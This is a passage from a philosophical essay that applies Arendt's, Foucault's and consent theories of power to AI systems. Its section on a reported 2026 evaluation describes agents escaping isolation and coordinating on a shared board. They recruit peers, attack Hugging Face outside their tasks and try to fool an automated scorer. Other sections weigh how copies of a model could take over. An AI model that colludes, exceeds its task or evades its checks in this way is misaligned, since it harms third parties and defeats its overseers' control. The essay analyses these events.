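On the causal version, people who have submitted to violence never go on to act together with those who used it. This seems false. Many states began with a conquest, and later generations of the conquered have willingly paid their taxes and fought in their armies. Arendt could reply that the power of such a state arose only when these people came together, and that the conquest merely preceded it. She credits Karl Marx with a similar thought about revolutions, whose violence he compared to the labour pangs that precede a birth but do not cause it. Bernstein likewise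 says that, for Arendt, violence may be necessary to get rid of an oppressor but can never bring about a revolution by itself, since people must also found a new order together. This reply is reasonable, but it still allows a conqueror to win by violence and his heirs to have real power.

Arendt also claims that those who win by substituting violence for power diminish their own power. She thought that British rule by violence abroad would eventually affect government in England itself. Her extreme case was Stalin's terror, which turned on his own supporters because he feared any group that could act together. In her view, his officials abandoned terror after his death because they realised that it would paralyse the country. In a note to the original essay, Arendt adds that when police terror eased during the Second World War, the Soviet people could "again gather together" and defeat the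 invader.

These examples make it plausible that violence often weakens the people who use it, but they provide much less evidence about how soon this happens. Stalin ruled for about a quarter of a century, so any weakening came too late for millions of his victims.

Arendt's definitions don't protect anyone in the meantime. The general alone in his bunker has no power in her sense, but she would agree that his automatic weapons can hold the city. She says herself that robot soldiers could end violence's dependence on power.

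### Legitimacy without justification

Arendt says that power needs legitimacy but no justification, while violence can be justified but can never be legitimate. She uses "justification" to mean an appeal to a future end. Violence is a means, so we can always ask what it is for, and its justification becomes less convincing as the end gets further away. Shooting an attacker who has raised a knife is much easier to justify than shooting a stranger for the sake of a better society in fifty years.

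Legitimacy, on the other hand, comes from the past. Suppose the residents of a valley agree to form a council, and a newcomer later asks what right it has to close a road. The council can point to the agreement that set it up. It may also have to explain why closing the road is a good idea, but that would justify the policy, not the council's power itself. Arendt thinks a group's power comes before its aims, because people must be able to act together before they can choose ends and means as a group. That is why she calls power "an end in itself".

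A group can have power in this sense and still do wrong. Arendt says that a majority without legal limits can suppress minorities very effectively, and can do so without violence. But her distinction makes it easy to overlook the question of whether the valley would be better off without the council. The fact that people once came together to create an institution doesn't settle that, especially for those they left out.

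Bernstein objects to Arendt's remark that no one questions violence in self-defence. He accepts this when someone is about to kill you, but points out that political leaders constantly abuse the excuse, and he thinks a similar one is used to justify American drone strikes. Arendt never worked out when violence is justified, although she had no doubts in 1941, when she called for a Jewish army to fight Hitler.

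### Whether she describes an ideal

Presbey reports that Habermas and the philosopher David Luban read Arendt's concept of power as normative. On this view, she is recommending a radical kind of democracy, not describing the world, where violent governments seem to have plenty of power. Luban adds that Weber's concept may be just as normative, but in favour of existing rulers. Bernstein denies that Arendt was nostalgic for an idealised Greek city. He argues that her account of politics grew out of her study of Nazi concentration camps, which she saw as an attempt to destroy people's capacity to act. He calls her "brutally realistic" about what violence can do to power.

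Arendt can be realistic about violence and still idealise power. Her favourite examples are groups of equals who deliberate and then bind themselves by promises, such as the settlers who signed the Mayflower Compact. Presbey, who otherwise defends her, argues that a group can act in concert without equality, deliberation or promises. Malcolm X worked for years as an obedient follower of Elijah Muhammad, the leader of the Nation of Islam, and only later began to develop his own ideas. Presbey thinks he was more fulfilled in the later period, but his earlier obedience had made the Nation more powerful. Presbey concludes that Arendt must accept that a group of unthinking followers has power, even if she considers it dangerous.

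Arendt's account describes the world much better if we drop the requirement of equality. Presbey suggests that most successful repressive governments have a power base in a minority of the population, the army or a foreign superpower. The members of that base have power with one another and use it to dominate everyone else. This explains how violent governments can last, but it also makes Arendt's view much less comforting. Fifty officers who trust one another can have power in her sense, and may keep it as long as the rest of the country cannot organise.

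## Whether AI systems can act together in Arendt's sense

If fifty officers who trust one another can have power in Arendt's sense, perhaps fifty AI systems that cooperate can have it too. That depends on whether they can act in her demanding sense of the word. *The Human Condition* (Arendt, 1958) distinguishes action from labour, which keeps our bodies alive, and from work, which produces lasting things such as tables and houses. Action takes place directly between people, so unlike making a table, it can't be done alone.

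### Distinct actors, speech and new beginnings

For Arendt, the basic condition for action is plurality, which means that many people share the earth and no two of them are the same. People have to be alike enough to understand one another, but if they were not also distinct, she says, signs and sounds would be enough to communicate their identical needs. Action would be an "unnecessary luxury" if people were "endlessly reproducible repetitions of the same model". That last phrase describes copies of an AI system almost exactly, though she was not writing about computers.

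Arendt thinks actors also have to speak, because speech reveals who is acting. Without speech, she says, we would have "performing robots" instead of acting people. Who someone is differs from what he is, which includes the talents and faults he may share with others. Arendt thinks we know who Socrates was better than who Aristotle was, although Socrates wrote nothing, because we know the story of Socrates's life.

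Finally, to act is to begin something that nobody could have expected from what came before. Arendt traces this ability to "natality", the fact that every birth brings someone new into the world. The person who begins an enterprise needs others to complete it, and they need him to give them an occasion to act. Agamemnon led the Greek kings at Troy on these terms. A ruler who only gives orders can claim what many people achieved as his own, which creates the illusion that his power comes from standing alone.

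### The argument that no AI system qualifies

These conditions suggest an argument that AI systems cannot have power:

1. Only beings that act together can have power.
2. Beings can act only if they are distinct from one another, reveal who they are in speech and can begin something new.
3. Copies of an AI model are not distinct from one another.
4. An AI system's words reveal nobody.
5. An AI system cannot begin anything new.
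6. Therefore AI systems cannot have power, even in groups.

Given Arendt's definitions, either the claim about words or the claim about beginnings would, if true, be enough to show that AI systems cannot act together. The claim about copies would not be enough, because a group could consist of different models. Arendt thought that the "giant computers" of the 1950s merely replaced and improved human labour power, as other machines do. But the computers she was writing about did fast arithmetic and could not hold a conversation.

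Copies of a model start out the same but may diverge once they have different tasks and information. Deciding how many actors they then amount to requires an account of joint action.

The claim that an AI system's words reveal nobody is plausible if "somebody" means a conscious person. However, Arendt says that people reveal themselves in front of others, and that who a person is appears clearly to those others but probably remains hidden from the person himself. If so, inner experience may not be what matters. AI systems could learn from each other's records that one keeps its word and another does not.

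A critic can say that AI systems cannot begin anything new because whatever they do follows from their training and instructions. Language models (systems trained to produce text) usually choose words partly at random, so their output may be unpredictable, but a roulette wheel is also unpredictable and begins nothing. A defender of AI action will reply that upbringing and circumstances also shape what people do. If Arendt's answer is that only someone who was born can begin anything, that excludes AI systems by definition but does not help us predict what a group of them could bring about.

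A functional reading of the three conditions keeps what each contributes to acting together and drops the requirement that the actors be human. On this reading, systems are distinct if they know different things and can disagree or refuse. They speak if their messages let others know which system has done or promised what. They begin something if one of them proposes a plan that nobody assigned and others take it up.

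Arendt would probably reject the functional reading, which leaves out her claim that speech and action matter because people show who they are in them. If cooperation were only a means to an end, she says, "mute violence" could often reach the same end more easily. The omission matters little for anyone worried about AI takeover, because coordinated systems could seize a city whether or not they had unique selves to reveal.

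### What joint action requires

When it starts to rain, forty people in a park may all run to the same shelter without doing anything together. To apply the functional reading, we need a way to tell this kind of behaviour from joint action. The American philosopher Michael Bratman proposed one in *Shared Intention* (1993). Roughly, two people share an intention to paint a house together if:

- each intends that they paint it together;
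- each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and by way of plans that fit together; and
- all of this is common knowledge between them.

The two painters' plans don't have to be the same. One painter may care only about the colour and the other only about the price, and they can settle on cheap red paint. But if one insists on red all over and the other on blue all over, their plans do not fit. For full cooperation, Bratman also expects each painter to respond to what the other is doing and to help when the other gets stuck. The people in the park meet none of these conditions, since each would have run to the shelter anyway.

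Bratman understands an intention as a commitment that settles what to do and guides further planning. A system that adopts a plan, keeps to it and fits its later steps around it has something that plays this role, whether or not it also has experiences.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask a further question in *Group Agency* (2011), namely when a group is an agent in its own right. They think an agent needs a picture of how things are, goals for how things should be, and the ability to act on the picture to further the goals. One of their examples is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright, so their standard for agency is low. A group has more trouble meeting it, because its judgements have to be consistent. Suppose three people will open a school only if they have both money and a permit:

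| | Money? | Permit? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's beliefs are consistent, but different majorities believe that the group has the money, that it has the permit, and that it does not have both. To act as one agent, the group needs a procedure that sometimes overrules the majority on one of these questions.

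Two people can paint a house together without any such procedure, so joint action requires less than group agency. Arendt's idea of power seems to fall between the two. The group has to stay together for more than one task, but it doesn't have to think as one. She says mutual promises and an agreed purpose hold people together, and she contrasts this with "an identical will which somehow magically inspires them all".

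### One actor or a thousand

A developer that runs a thousand copies of one model has one trained model but a thousand running programs, each with its own task and memory. Which number matters depends on the question, and Arendt's account requires us to count actors. Her claim that power is never the property of an individual means that the copies could not hold power by themselves if they are one actor, but it does not rule this out if they are a thousand.

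If the thousand copies are one actor, they resemble the labour gang in *The Human Condition*, whose members work "as though they were one" and lose their sense of being separate. Arendt calls such unity antipolitical. She contrasts it with a community between a physician and a farmer, who have something to exchange because they are different. On this view the copies have strength, her word for what belongs to an individual, but no power, however much they achieve.

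An AI could be dangerous even if it had no power in Arendt's sense. She thinks that many people acting together can overpower a strong individual, because the human body limits how strong one person can be. An AI that can add bodies by copying itself does not have that limit, so it might overpower everyone else.

If the copies are a thousand actors, they can have power together, though no copy has any by itself. Arendt's claim about individuals then applies to them as it does to people, and it does not exclude AI systems from power. If the copies took over, it would be wrong to say that a single AI had done so, since the power would belong to the group, which could lose it if the copies quarrelled. But such a group might be unusually easy to assemble, because a developer can add members by running the program again and does not have to find willing recruits, as a human leader does.

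Whether the copies count as one actor or many depends on how they behave, because sharing a model does not settle the question. Identical twins have nearly the same genes and still count as two people, since they live separate lives. If every copy would make the same decision whatever the others told it, extra copies can do more work but do not add actors. If they have to inform one another, and can disagree or refuse, there is a good case for counting them separately. The answer may also change over time or differ between questions. A thousand copies might agree without discussion that they want to win a game and then argue for hours about how to do it.

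### Conventions that nobody intended

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models could settle on a shared convention without anyone coordinating them. In the main experiment, 24 agents running on the same model played a naming game. In each game, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If they picked the same letter, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see the results of its last five games. Its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a larger population, and it earned nothing extra if everyone agreed.

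With three of the four models tested, a population of agents still settled on one letter within about fifteen rounds of play. Populations of 200 did so at a similar speed.

The agents' individual preferences could not always explain which letter won. In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, yet populations tended to settle on M. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents reacted to their memories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next about 85 per cent of the time. With the letters in this history swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. This asymmetry grew as the agents kept meeting.

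Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. It took between 2 and 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. For the model with the lowest threshold, a single agent among 48 was enough. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

Critics have argued that results like these are "observationally equivalent to data leakage", meaning that the models may just be reproducing text about such games from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters accept that more work is needed and mention preliminary results on how populations differ from single models.

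Even if the critics are wrong, the experiments do not show joint action. The agents adapted to one another, unlike the people running from the rain. But no agent could intend that the population settle on M, because none had information that a population existed. The researchers had also programmed the committed minority to repeat a letter, so its members neither planned nor recruited anyone. The result is still worrying, since it suggests that a few committed agents can sometimes change what a whole population does without acting in concert.

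### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a place where they could leave messages for one another. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They estimate that about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model.

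The main message board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one of them wrote in its reasoning. Arendt retells a Roman story that fits this moment. The senate once considered making slaves dress alike, but rejected the idea because the slaves would then recognise one another and become aware of their potential power.

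The agents behaved in some ways like a single actor. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often immediately understood messages that seemed too short to follow, perhaps because the senders were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Arendt would expect this of beings who are not distinct. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, as if two copies had the same idea. But a later agent seems to have learned the idea from another, since it saw the other's mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention and made one for itself.

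In other ways the agents needed to be told things and to know who was telling them. About 25,000 messages addressed particular agents. Agents named themselves, often after their tasks, and one chose a name to distinguish itself from another agent with the same task. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. Nineteen agents set up signatures and sent 429 signed messages. A signature shows only that the same agent sent two messages. This is much less than Arendt meant by revealing who one is, but it is enough for others to hold an agent to its word.

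The agents also divided up the work. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. They developed rules that let an agent put a shared project on hold or veto a step. In one case, a file managed by an agent called B disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to restore it because the rules allowed only B to write to that location. The teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. B thanked the teammate when it came back. The rules did not always work so well. Another agent allowed only about forty seconds for objections before it went ahead.

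Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to take part, in one case with the words "please honor commit". But the agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew minutes before submitting its own work, putting its score ahead of the common project because it judged the risk too great. If the copies had simply been one actor, they would not have needed promises or pressure.

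On the functional reading, the small teams acted jointly. The agents in B's team shared an aim, made their plans fit together, knew about one another's parts and helped when something went wrong. This comes close to meeting Bratman's conditions, if states that play the role of intentions count as intentions.

The 700 attackers as a whole are a harder case. They had several coordinators and no reliable way to reach a common view, so they were probably not a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. They look more like a crowd containing many organised teams. Much of their effort also rested on a shared mistake. They wanted to learn how to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check how they had reached their answers, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never set up that check.

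Correlated behaviour probably explains part of what happened. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for a while when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. That would suggest a very persuasive cause if the agents were people, but because they were copies, it may show one model's inclination repeated several hundred times, though at least one agent decided not to take part. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, and joined because they expected the results to be useful and tended to help their "peers". According to one researcher, OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, so some may have treated other agents' requests as instructions. A common inclination explains why so many were willing, but not how they used one another's discoveries, or reached results that Wijk and colleagues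 think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI assistants to read most of the material. They warn that these assistants may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. Still, the messages survive, and the investigators could trace nearly all of those they sampled to the agents that sent them. The evidence of joint action in the functional sense is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that the whole group shared a single intention is much weaker.

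Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity on the board fell sharply, and the next day Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. This fits Arendt's view that power vanishes when a group disperses and that nobody can keep it in reserve. However, the messages were still on the board, and a later set of agents found it and adopted the first group's way of signing messages.

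## Foucault: power as diffuse and productive

Arendt thought power belongs to groups, but Michel Foucault thought it belongs to no one. He believed political thinkers had paid too much attention to kings and laws, asking who had the right to rule and what a ruler could forbid. Foucault wanted to know how a schoolboy learns to sit still, or how a patient comes to think of himself as abnormal, when no king has ordered either.

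Foucault developed his view in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), a history of the prison, and in the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976). He states it most exactly in the essay *The Subject and Power* (1982), where he says that his main topic was always how people become "subjects", rather than power itself. For him, becoming a subject means both coming under someone's control and becoming tied to an identity of one's own.

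### Acting on other people's actions

Foucault says that power is "exercised rather than possessed". A landowner still owns his land while he sleeps, but on Foucault's view power exists only when someone puts it into action. In a passage included in *Michel Foucault* (Hendricks, 2014), a set of quotations for students, Foucault adds that power passes through individuals, who both submit to it and exercise it. A foreman who hurries his workers because the manager is hurrying him does both.

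For Foucault, to exercise power is to act on what other people do or might do. He calls this "government", a word that in the sixteenth century also covered the direction of children, families, souls and the sick. Ways to govern people in this broad sense include threatening them and making one option easier or more attractive than the rest.

A defender of the capacity account will object that a judge on holiday sentences nobody but still seems to have more power than her gardener. Foucault can partly answer this, because he says that every power relation depends on differences in legal status, wealth or skill, and the judge keeps her office and training while she is away. But this answer brings him closer to the capacity account than his slogan suggests, since someone who knew all about the judge's position would know a good deal about what she could do. The two accounts still disagree mainly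 about where that position comes from. Foucault thinks such differences are results of power relations as well as conditions for them, so we can't treat them as facts about the judge alone.

### Power and capacity

Foucault explicitly separates power from "capacity", the ability to use, change or destroy things, which may come from a person's body or from instruments. The castaway who catches fish has a capacity, but he enters a power relation only when the hungry woman arrives and he starts to direct what she does.

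Much of what the capacity account calls power is what Foucault calls capacity. Of the resources on Carlsmith's list, energy, computing power and infrastructure are means of acting on things, while social influence works through what other people do. So Foucault doesn't deny that one agent could have most of what Carlsmith describes, but he doesn't call it power, and he studies something else. This makes his version of the constitutive claim easy to accept, but no predictions follow from it, as with any constitutive claim.

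Foucault treats communication as a third kind of relation, alongside capacities and power relations, and thinks the three always overlap in practice. A school, for example, teaches skills through lessons and questions, and it keeps order through supervision, rewards and ranks. None of these would work well without the others.

Like Arendt, Foucault distinguishes power from violence, which acts directly on bodies and things. But he doesn't consider them opposites. He says the exercise of power always relies on violence or consent, and often on both, but power consists in neither.

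### Why power needs free subjects

Foucault thinks that people can exercise power only over those who have several possible ways of behaving. A guard who carries a prisoner to his cell is applying force to a body. If the guard orders him to walk, the prisoner could sit down on the floor instead, and the threat of punishment influences which he chooses. On Foucault's view, only the order is an exercise of power. He says that slavery is not a power relation when the slave is in chains, because then it is physical constraint.

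In a January 1984 interview, *The Ethics of the Concern for Self as a Practice of Freedom*, Foucault answers critics who say that if power is everywhere, nobody is free. He replies that power relations exist throughout society because freedom exists throughout society, and that if no resistance were possible, there would be no power relation.

The freedom Foucault has in mind can be very slight, however. He says that even someone with "total power" over another person has it only because that person could still kill himself, for instance by jumping out of the window, or kill his master. This answers the critics' logical point, but such a slight freedom would hardly reassure the person under that power.

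### Strategies that nobody designed

In *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault says that power is everywhere because it comes from everywhere. He doesn't think the state creates it and passes it down. Instead, large-scale domination grows out of many local relations, such as those within families. A father does not get his authority at home from the king, but campaigns to control the birth rate could make use of the way families were already organised.

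Foucault describes power relations as "both intentional and nonsubjective". People who exercise power have aims, and are often open about them, but nobody may have chosen the overall pattern. He tells us not to look for a headquarters. Resistance is just as scattered, and a revolution becomes possible when many separate points of resistance join up.

For example, suppose every landlord in a town starts to ask for a reference from the tenant's employer. Each landlord only wants tenants who pay on time. But workers become afraid to quarrel with their bosses, who find they can pay them less. The result looks like a plot against the workers, although none of the landlords was thinking about wages.

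The example shows that Foucault's idea is coherent, but not that it fits any particular piece of history. To show that it does, we would have to trace each link, as we can with the landlords. Foucault says that local tactics end up "attracting and propagating one another", but the phrase doesn't explain how.

### The panopticon

Foucault's best-known example of conduct shaped without commands is the panopticon, a building that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed for prisons, workshops, schools and asylums. The cells form a ring around a central tower. Each cell has one window facing outwards and another facing the tower, so the light from behind shows the inmate's outline. Solid walls stop inmates from seeing or talking to each other. Blinds and partitions in the tower stop the inmates from knowing whether anyone is inside it.

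Suppose the inspector watches each cell for only one hour in twenty. An inmate who knew which hour it was could behave well then and do as he liked for the other nineteen. Since he can't know, and wants to avoid punishment, he behaves well for all twenty. Eventually he may do so out of habit. He has begun to supervise himself and so, as Foucault puts it, plays both roles, inspector and inmate. Bentham was surprised that such a building could be so light, needing no chains or heavy locks.

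It doesn't matter much who is in the Panopticon's tower. Bentham thought that the director's family, friends or servants could take his place. Foucault adds that the observer's motives make no difference, so a curious child would do as well as a philosopher. On Dahl's measure, the inspector's power over an inmate on a given afternoon might be zero, since the inmate would behave the same way if the inspector had gone home. Yet the inmate is clearly not choosing his conduct freely. Foucault attributes this constraint to the arrangement of walls, light and lines of sight.

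But the panopticon still depends on people. If the inmates discovered that nobody would ever punish them, many would stop behaving. Someone also has to pay for the building and decide whom to lock up in it. The panopticon shows only that it may not matter which person exercises power, not that power can exist without people.

### What examinations produce

Foucault insists that power produces things, including habits, knowledge and kinds of person, as well as restraining people. The school examination illustrates this better than the panopticon, which mostly keeps people from misbehaving.

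Foucault describes French schools that tested their pupils constantly. The Brothers of the Christian Schools wanted an examination every day, with spelling on the first day of the week and arithmetic on the second. Their pupils could also earn points and use them to get out of a punishment. At the École Militaire, the best pupils wore a silver epaulette and the worst a brown woollen one. For a time there was also a "shameful" class, whose members wore sackcloth. Boys moved up or down according to regular reports on their character and behaviour.

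In such a system, an examination gives a pupil a mark, which lets his teachers compare him with everyone else. The usual result becomes a norm, and his distance from it becomes a fact about him. The school records this, and later teachers treat him accordingly. In the end he may see himself the same way without anyone ordering him to, like the boy who thought he was "only a 'C' student".

Foucault thinks that teachers also learned from constantly examining their pupils, which made a science of teaching possible, and that regular hospital rounds did something similar for medicine. He believes that power and knowledge always develop together. In the 1984 interview, he says that psychiatry's links to institutions of power do not show that its findings are false or its treatments useless, and he calls the view that such knowledge is bogus a "horrible exaggeration".

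Foucault's claim that power produces individuals is easy to overstate. Some boys would be worse at arithmetic than others even if nobody tested them. The school creates the rank, the file and the treatment that follows. These can change a boy a great deal, but they act on someone who already has abilities and wishes of his own.

### Power relations and states of domination

In the 1984 interview, Foucault says he had not meant that every power relation is equally sinister, though his early books can give that impression. An older man may intimidate a younger one at the start of a conversation and be intimidated by the younger man's youth before it ends. This kind of power can pass from one person to the other and does no harm. He also sees nothing wrong in a teacher telling pupils what to do because she knows more than they do.

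He contrasts such relations with states of domination, in which one side stays more powerful and the other has very little room to act. His example is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A wife could deceive her husband, take money from him or refuse him sex, so she had some power, but nothing she did could reverse their positions. Foucault thinks that no society could exist without power relations, and that we should aim to have as little domination as possible.

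Freyenhagen (2026), in *A minimum of domination*, notes that Foucault is not entirely clear whether domination is a separate category or one end of a scale. The marriage example suggests a scale, because the wife still has some freedom. Freyenhagen also distinguishes states of domination from effects of domination, which occur when people accept power relations as if they were inevitable. A wife might have good grounds for divorce but never consider it because she believes marriages cannot end. He thinks theory can help most with these effects, since people may act differently once they see that an arrangement could change.

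### Fraser, Taylor and Lukes

The American philosopher Nancy Fraser complained in the 1980s that Foucault had no way to tell acceptable forms of power from unacceptable ones. He plainly condemned much of what he described in his books, but she could not find the standard he was using. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor called Foucault's position incoherent. Taylor thought it made no sense to expose power unless somebody could become freer as a result, and Foucault seemed to offer only the replacement of one system of power with another.

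Freyenhagen replies that Foucault does have a standard, which is to keep domination to a minimum. He thinks critics missed it because they were looking for a positive ideal with a philosophical foundation. One can oppose domination without a theory of the perfect society, just as a doctor can treat pain without a theory of perfect health.

This is a good answer to the charge that Foucault had no standard, but the standard may not be enough. A three-year-old cannot reverse her position with her parents and won't be able to for years, yet hardly anyone thinks her parents should aim to make this imbalance as small as possible. Foucault objects only to "arbitrary and unnecessary" authority over a child, so he must have some idea of which authority is necessary, which is close to what Fraser was asking for.

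Steven Lukes objected instead that if power is present in every relation and shapes everyone, then saying that power is at work in a school explains nothing about that school. He thought that much of Foucault's talk of power producing subjects merely restated the familiar point that people grow up in a society and absorb its norms. This criticism seems right about Foucault's most general claims. It is less damaging to the detailed ones, because his account of the panopticon leads to the specific prediction that people will behave better if they can't tell when someone is watching.

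Amy Allen defends Foucault against the charge that his subjects are mere products of power who can never free themselves. On her reading, he shows how people's ability to act depends on power relations, without denying that they have it. Someone whose habits come from a strict school can still examine those habits and change some. Allen's reading fits his later work, in which power requires people who could act otherwise. It leaves open how a person can know that her criticism of a norm isn't another product of her schooling, but this is a problem for other theories of power too.

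### Ranking systems and government by algorithm

Suppose many employers use an AI system to rank job applications, and people hear that it gives low scores to applicants with gaps in their careers. Applicants begin to avoid time off, and career advisers tell students to do the same. Recruiters interview only those at the top of the list, and the system then learns from the recruiters' choices. Soon nearly everyone with a good job has an unbroken career, which makes a gap look even stranger. All this can happen without anyone deciding that people should take less time off.

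Lazar and Maas would ask whether the system or its makers hold the power here. Foucault would say that power passes through both, and through the applicants who discipline themselves. But a simple ranking program is more like the tower in the panopticon, part of an arrangement through which people affect one another. It doesn't relay power in quite the way a foreman does, because it doesn't submit to or resist anyone.

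This description may understate the employers' responsibility. Like the bank in Maas's example, they can stop using the system tomorrow, but an applicant cannot. Foucault's account allows for this difference, since he never claims that everyone in a network is equally well placed, but we have to remember to ask about it.

The Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns argue that such systems amount to a new kind of government, which they call "algorithmic governmentality". First, organisations collect huge amounts of data, often for no particular purpose. Software then searches the data for correlations. Finally, the organisations use these correlations to predict what people will do and to change their surroundings in advance. If a customer's profile suggests that she is about to go elsewhere, a shop might offer her a discount before she has thought of leaving.

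Rouvroy and Berns think that this differs from the discipline Foucault described, because it bypasses people's understanding of themselves. The panopticon works only if the inmate knows about the tower, whereas profiling works even if the customer doesn't know she has a profile. She then has no reason to supervise herself and no obvious norm to resist. But the job applicants show that the contrast is incomplete. Once people learn roughly how a system scores them, they start adjusting their behavior to suit it, which is the kind of discipline Foucault described.

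### How writing assistants change what people write

An assistant that suggests words can affect people without scoring them or giving them orders. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha tested this in an experiment published in 2025. They asked 118 people, about half from India and half from the United States, to write short texts on subjects such as their favourite food and festival. In each country, half the participants wrote alone and half had an AI assistant that offered to complete their sentences.

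The assistant tended to suggest American favourites such as pizza and Christmas. Indian participants accepted about 25 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 19 per cent for the Americans, but they had to correct them more often and so saved less time. With the assistant's help, the Indians' writing became more like the Americans' in both style and content.

This is a good example of what Foucault meant by making some actions easier than others. The participants could ignore every suggestion, and nobody had set out to make Indians write like Americans. In studies of deliberate AI persuasion, by contrast, someone has chosen the conclusion in advance. However, the experiment was small and the tasks were short. It measured only what people wrote, not whether they came to think differently about their own festivals or would keep writing this way without the assistant.

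### Power outside the law

The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that the law cannot reach. He compares its rise to a change Foucault described in the history of the state. Kings had ruled mainly by laws, which forbid things and punish those who disobey. Modern governments came to rely more on arranging people's circumstances so that they would behave usefully, and courts had little control over these techniques.

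Veitch thinks that AI development follows a similar course in two stages. At first, companies operate within the law or in its gaps. When a company copies texts from the internet to train a model, its lawyers say this is legal and the writers say it is theft, but both sides agree the law applies. Later, the trained system makes decisions that no programmer made. It is not a legal person, it has no intentions that a court would recognise, and the threat of punishment does not affect it. Veitch therefore calls its conduct "a-legal", meaning neither legal nor illegal, and thinks that authoritarian states will have as much trouble controlling it as democracies will.

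The conclusion seems too strong. A dog is not a legal person either, and no judge can deter it with a fine, but the law can make its owner pay for the damage when it bites someone. Courts could hold the companies that run AI systems liable in the same way. Veitch has a better case where no owner can be found, and he cites work on AI agents that control their own funds and run on networks with no central operator. Even there, legal concepts may still apply, though enforcement would be a serious difficulty.

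The comparison with Foucault is also less gloomy than Veitch makes it. In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault says that power relations in families, schools and courts have increasingly come under state control. If AI followed that course, states would use it to govern more closely. That might be bad for citizens, but AI would not have replaced the state.

### Whether an AI system could have power on this account

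On Foucault's account, nobody possesses power, so neither an AI system nor a president could hold it. That claim is therefore no reason to worry less about AI in particular. A more useful question is whether an AI system could exercise power.

Foucault writes as if only people exercise power, but little in his account depends on this. If a child or a servant can take the inspector's place in the Panopticon without changing how the inmates behave, an AI system that watches them and reports what it sees could too. Foucault requires the people subject to power to be capable of acting otherwise, but he doesn't require the one who acts on them to have any special kind of inner life. He does say that power always comes with aims, which again makes systems that adapt to people better candidates for holding power than fixed formulas.

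An AI system could also take part in a state of domination. Suppose one system allocated all the jobs, housing and medical care in a country, and people could complain about its decisions or cheat in small ways but could never replace it. Their position would resemble that of the wife in Foucault's example.

The system that controls factories and weapons without any human support is harder to classify. If it threatens people who can still hide or fight back, it is exercising power over them. If it kills everyone, or locks them all up so that they can't act, it has only capacity in Foucault's sense, because no one is left whose actions it could guide.

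## Consent theories: why rulers depend on the ruled

For Foucault, a guard exercises power over a prisoner only if the prisoner could sit down on the floor instead of walking to his cell. Consent theorists hold that the prison governor's power comes from the people who obey him and is never his own. If every prisoner sat down and the guards went home, he would have no power left.

Consent theorists write for people who want to remove a ruler, so they mostly care about the causal claim that rulers fall when enough people refuse to obey.

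### La Boétie and Hume

Étienne de La Boétie's *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* is an early and forceful statement of this view. La Boétie, later a judge in Bordeaux, wrote it around 1550, when he was still a student. He asks why a million people put up with one man who is often weaker than most of them. He argues that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so his subjects must supply the eyes that spy on them and the hands that beat them. They don't need to attack him, because if they stop supporting him he will fall like a Colossus without its pedestal.

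La Boétie thinks people keep obeying mainly out of habit. The first generation submits to force, but their children grow up under the tyrant and take him for granted. Rulers also distract their subjects. When the people of Sardis rebelled, the Persian king Cyrus opened brothels, taverns and public games there instead of stationing an army, and never had to fight them again.

But La Boétie says the secret of domination is a chain of people who profit from it. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear. Six hundred profit under them and promote six thousand more, who govern provinces and handle money. Millions more are further down the chain. Almost as many people seem to gain from tyranny as would gain from freedom.

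This fits badly with La Boétie's advice, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." He may be right that a whole nation could free itself by refusing, but no single person can. An official who resigns loses his income, and someone else takes his post. A peasant who refuses alone gets a beating.

Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued more cautiously in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed always have more force. People may believe that the government is useful to them, that these rulers have a right to rule, or that everyone has a right to his property. Hume admits that people also obey out of fear, but he thinks fear cannot be the original source of a ruler's power. A tyrant can overpower only a few people himself. Everyone else fears the people who would carry out his orders, so his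 power depends on our opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". That presumption can be mistaken, as with the hundred guards who all hate a dictator but obey him because each believes the others are loyal.

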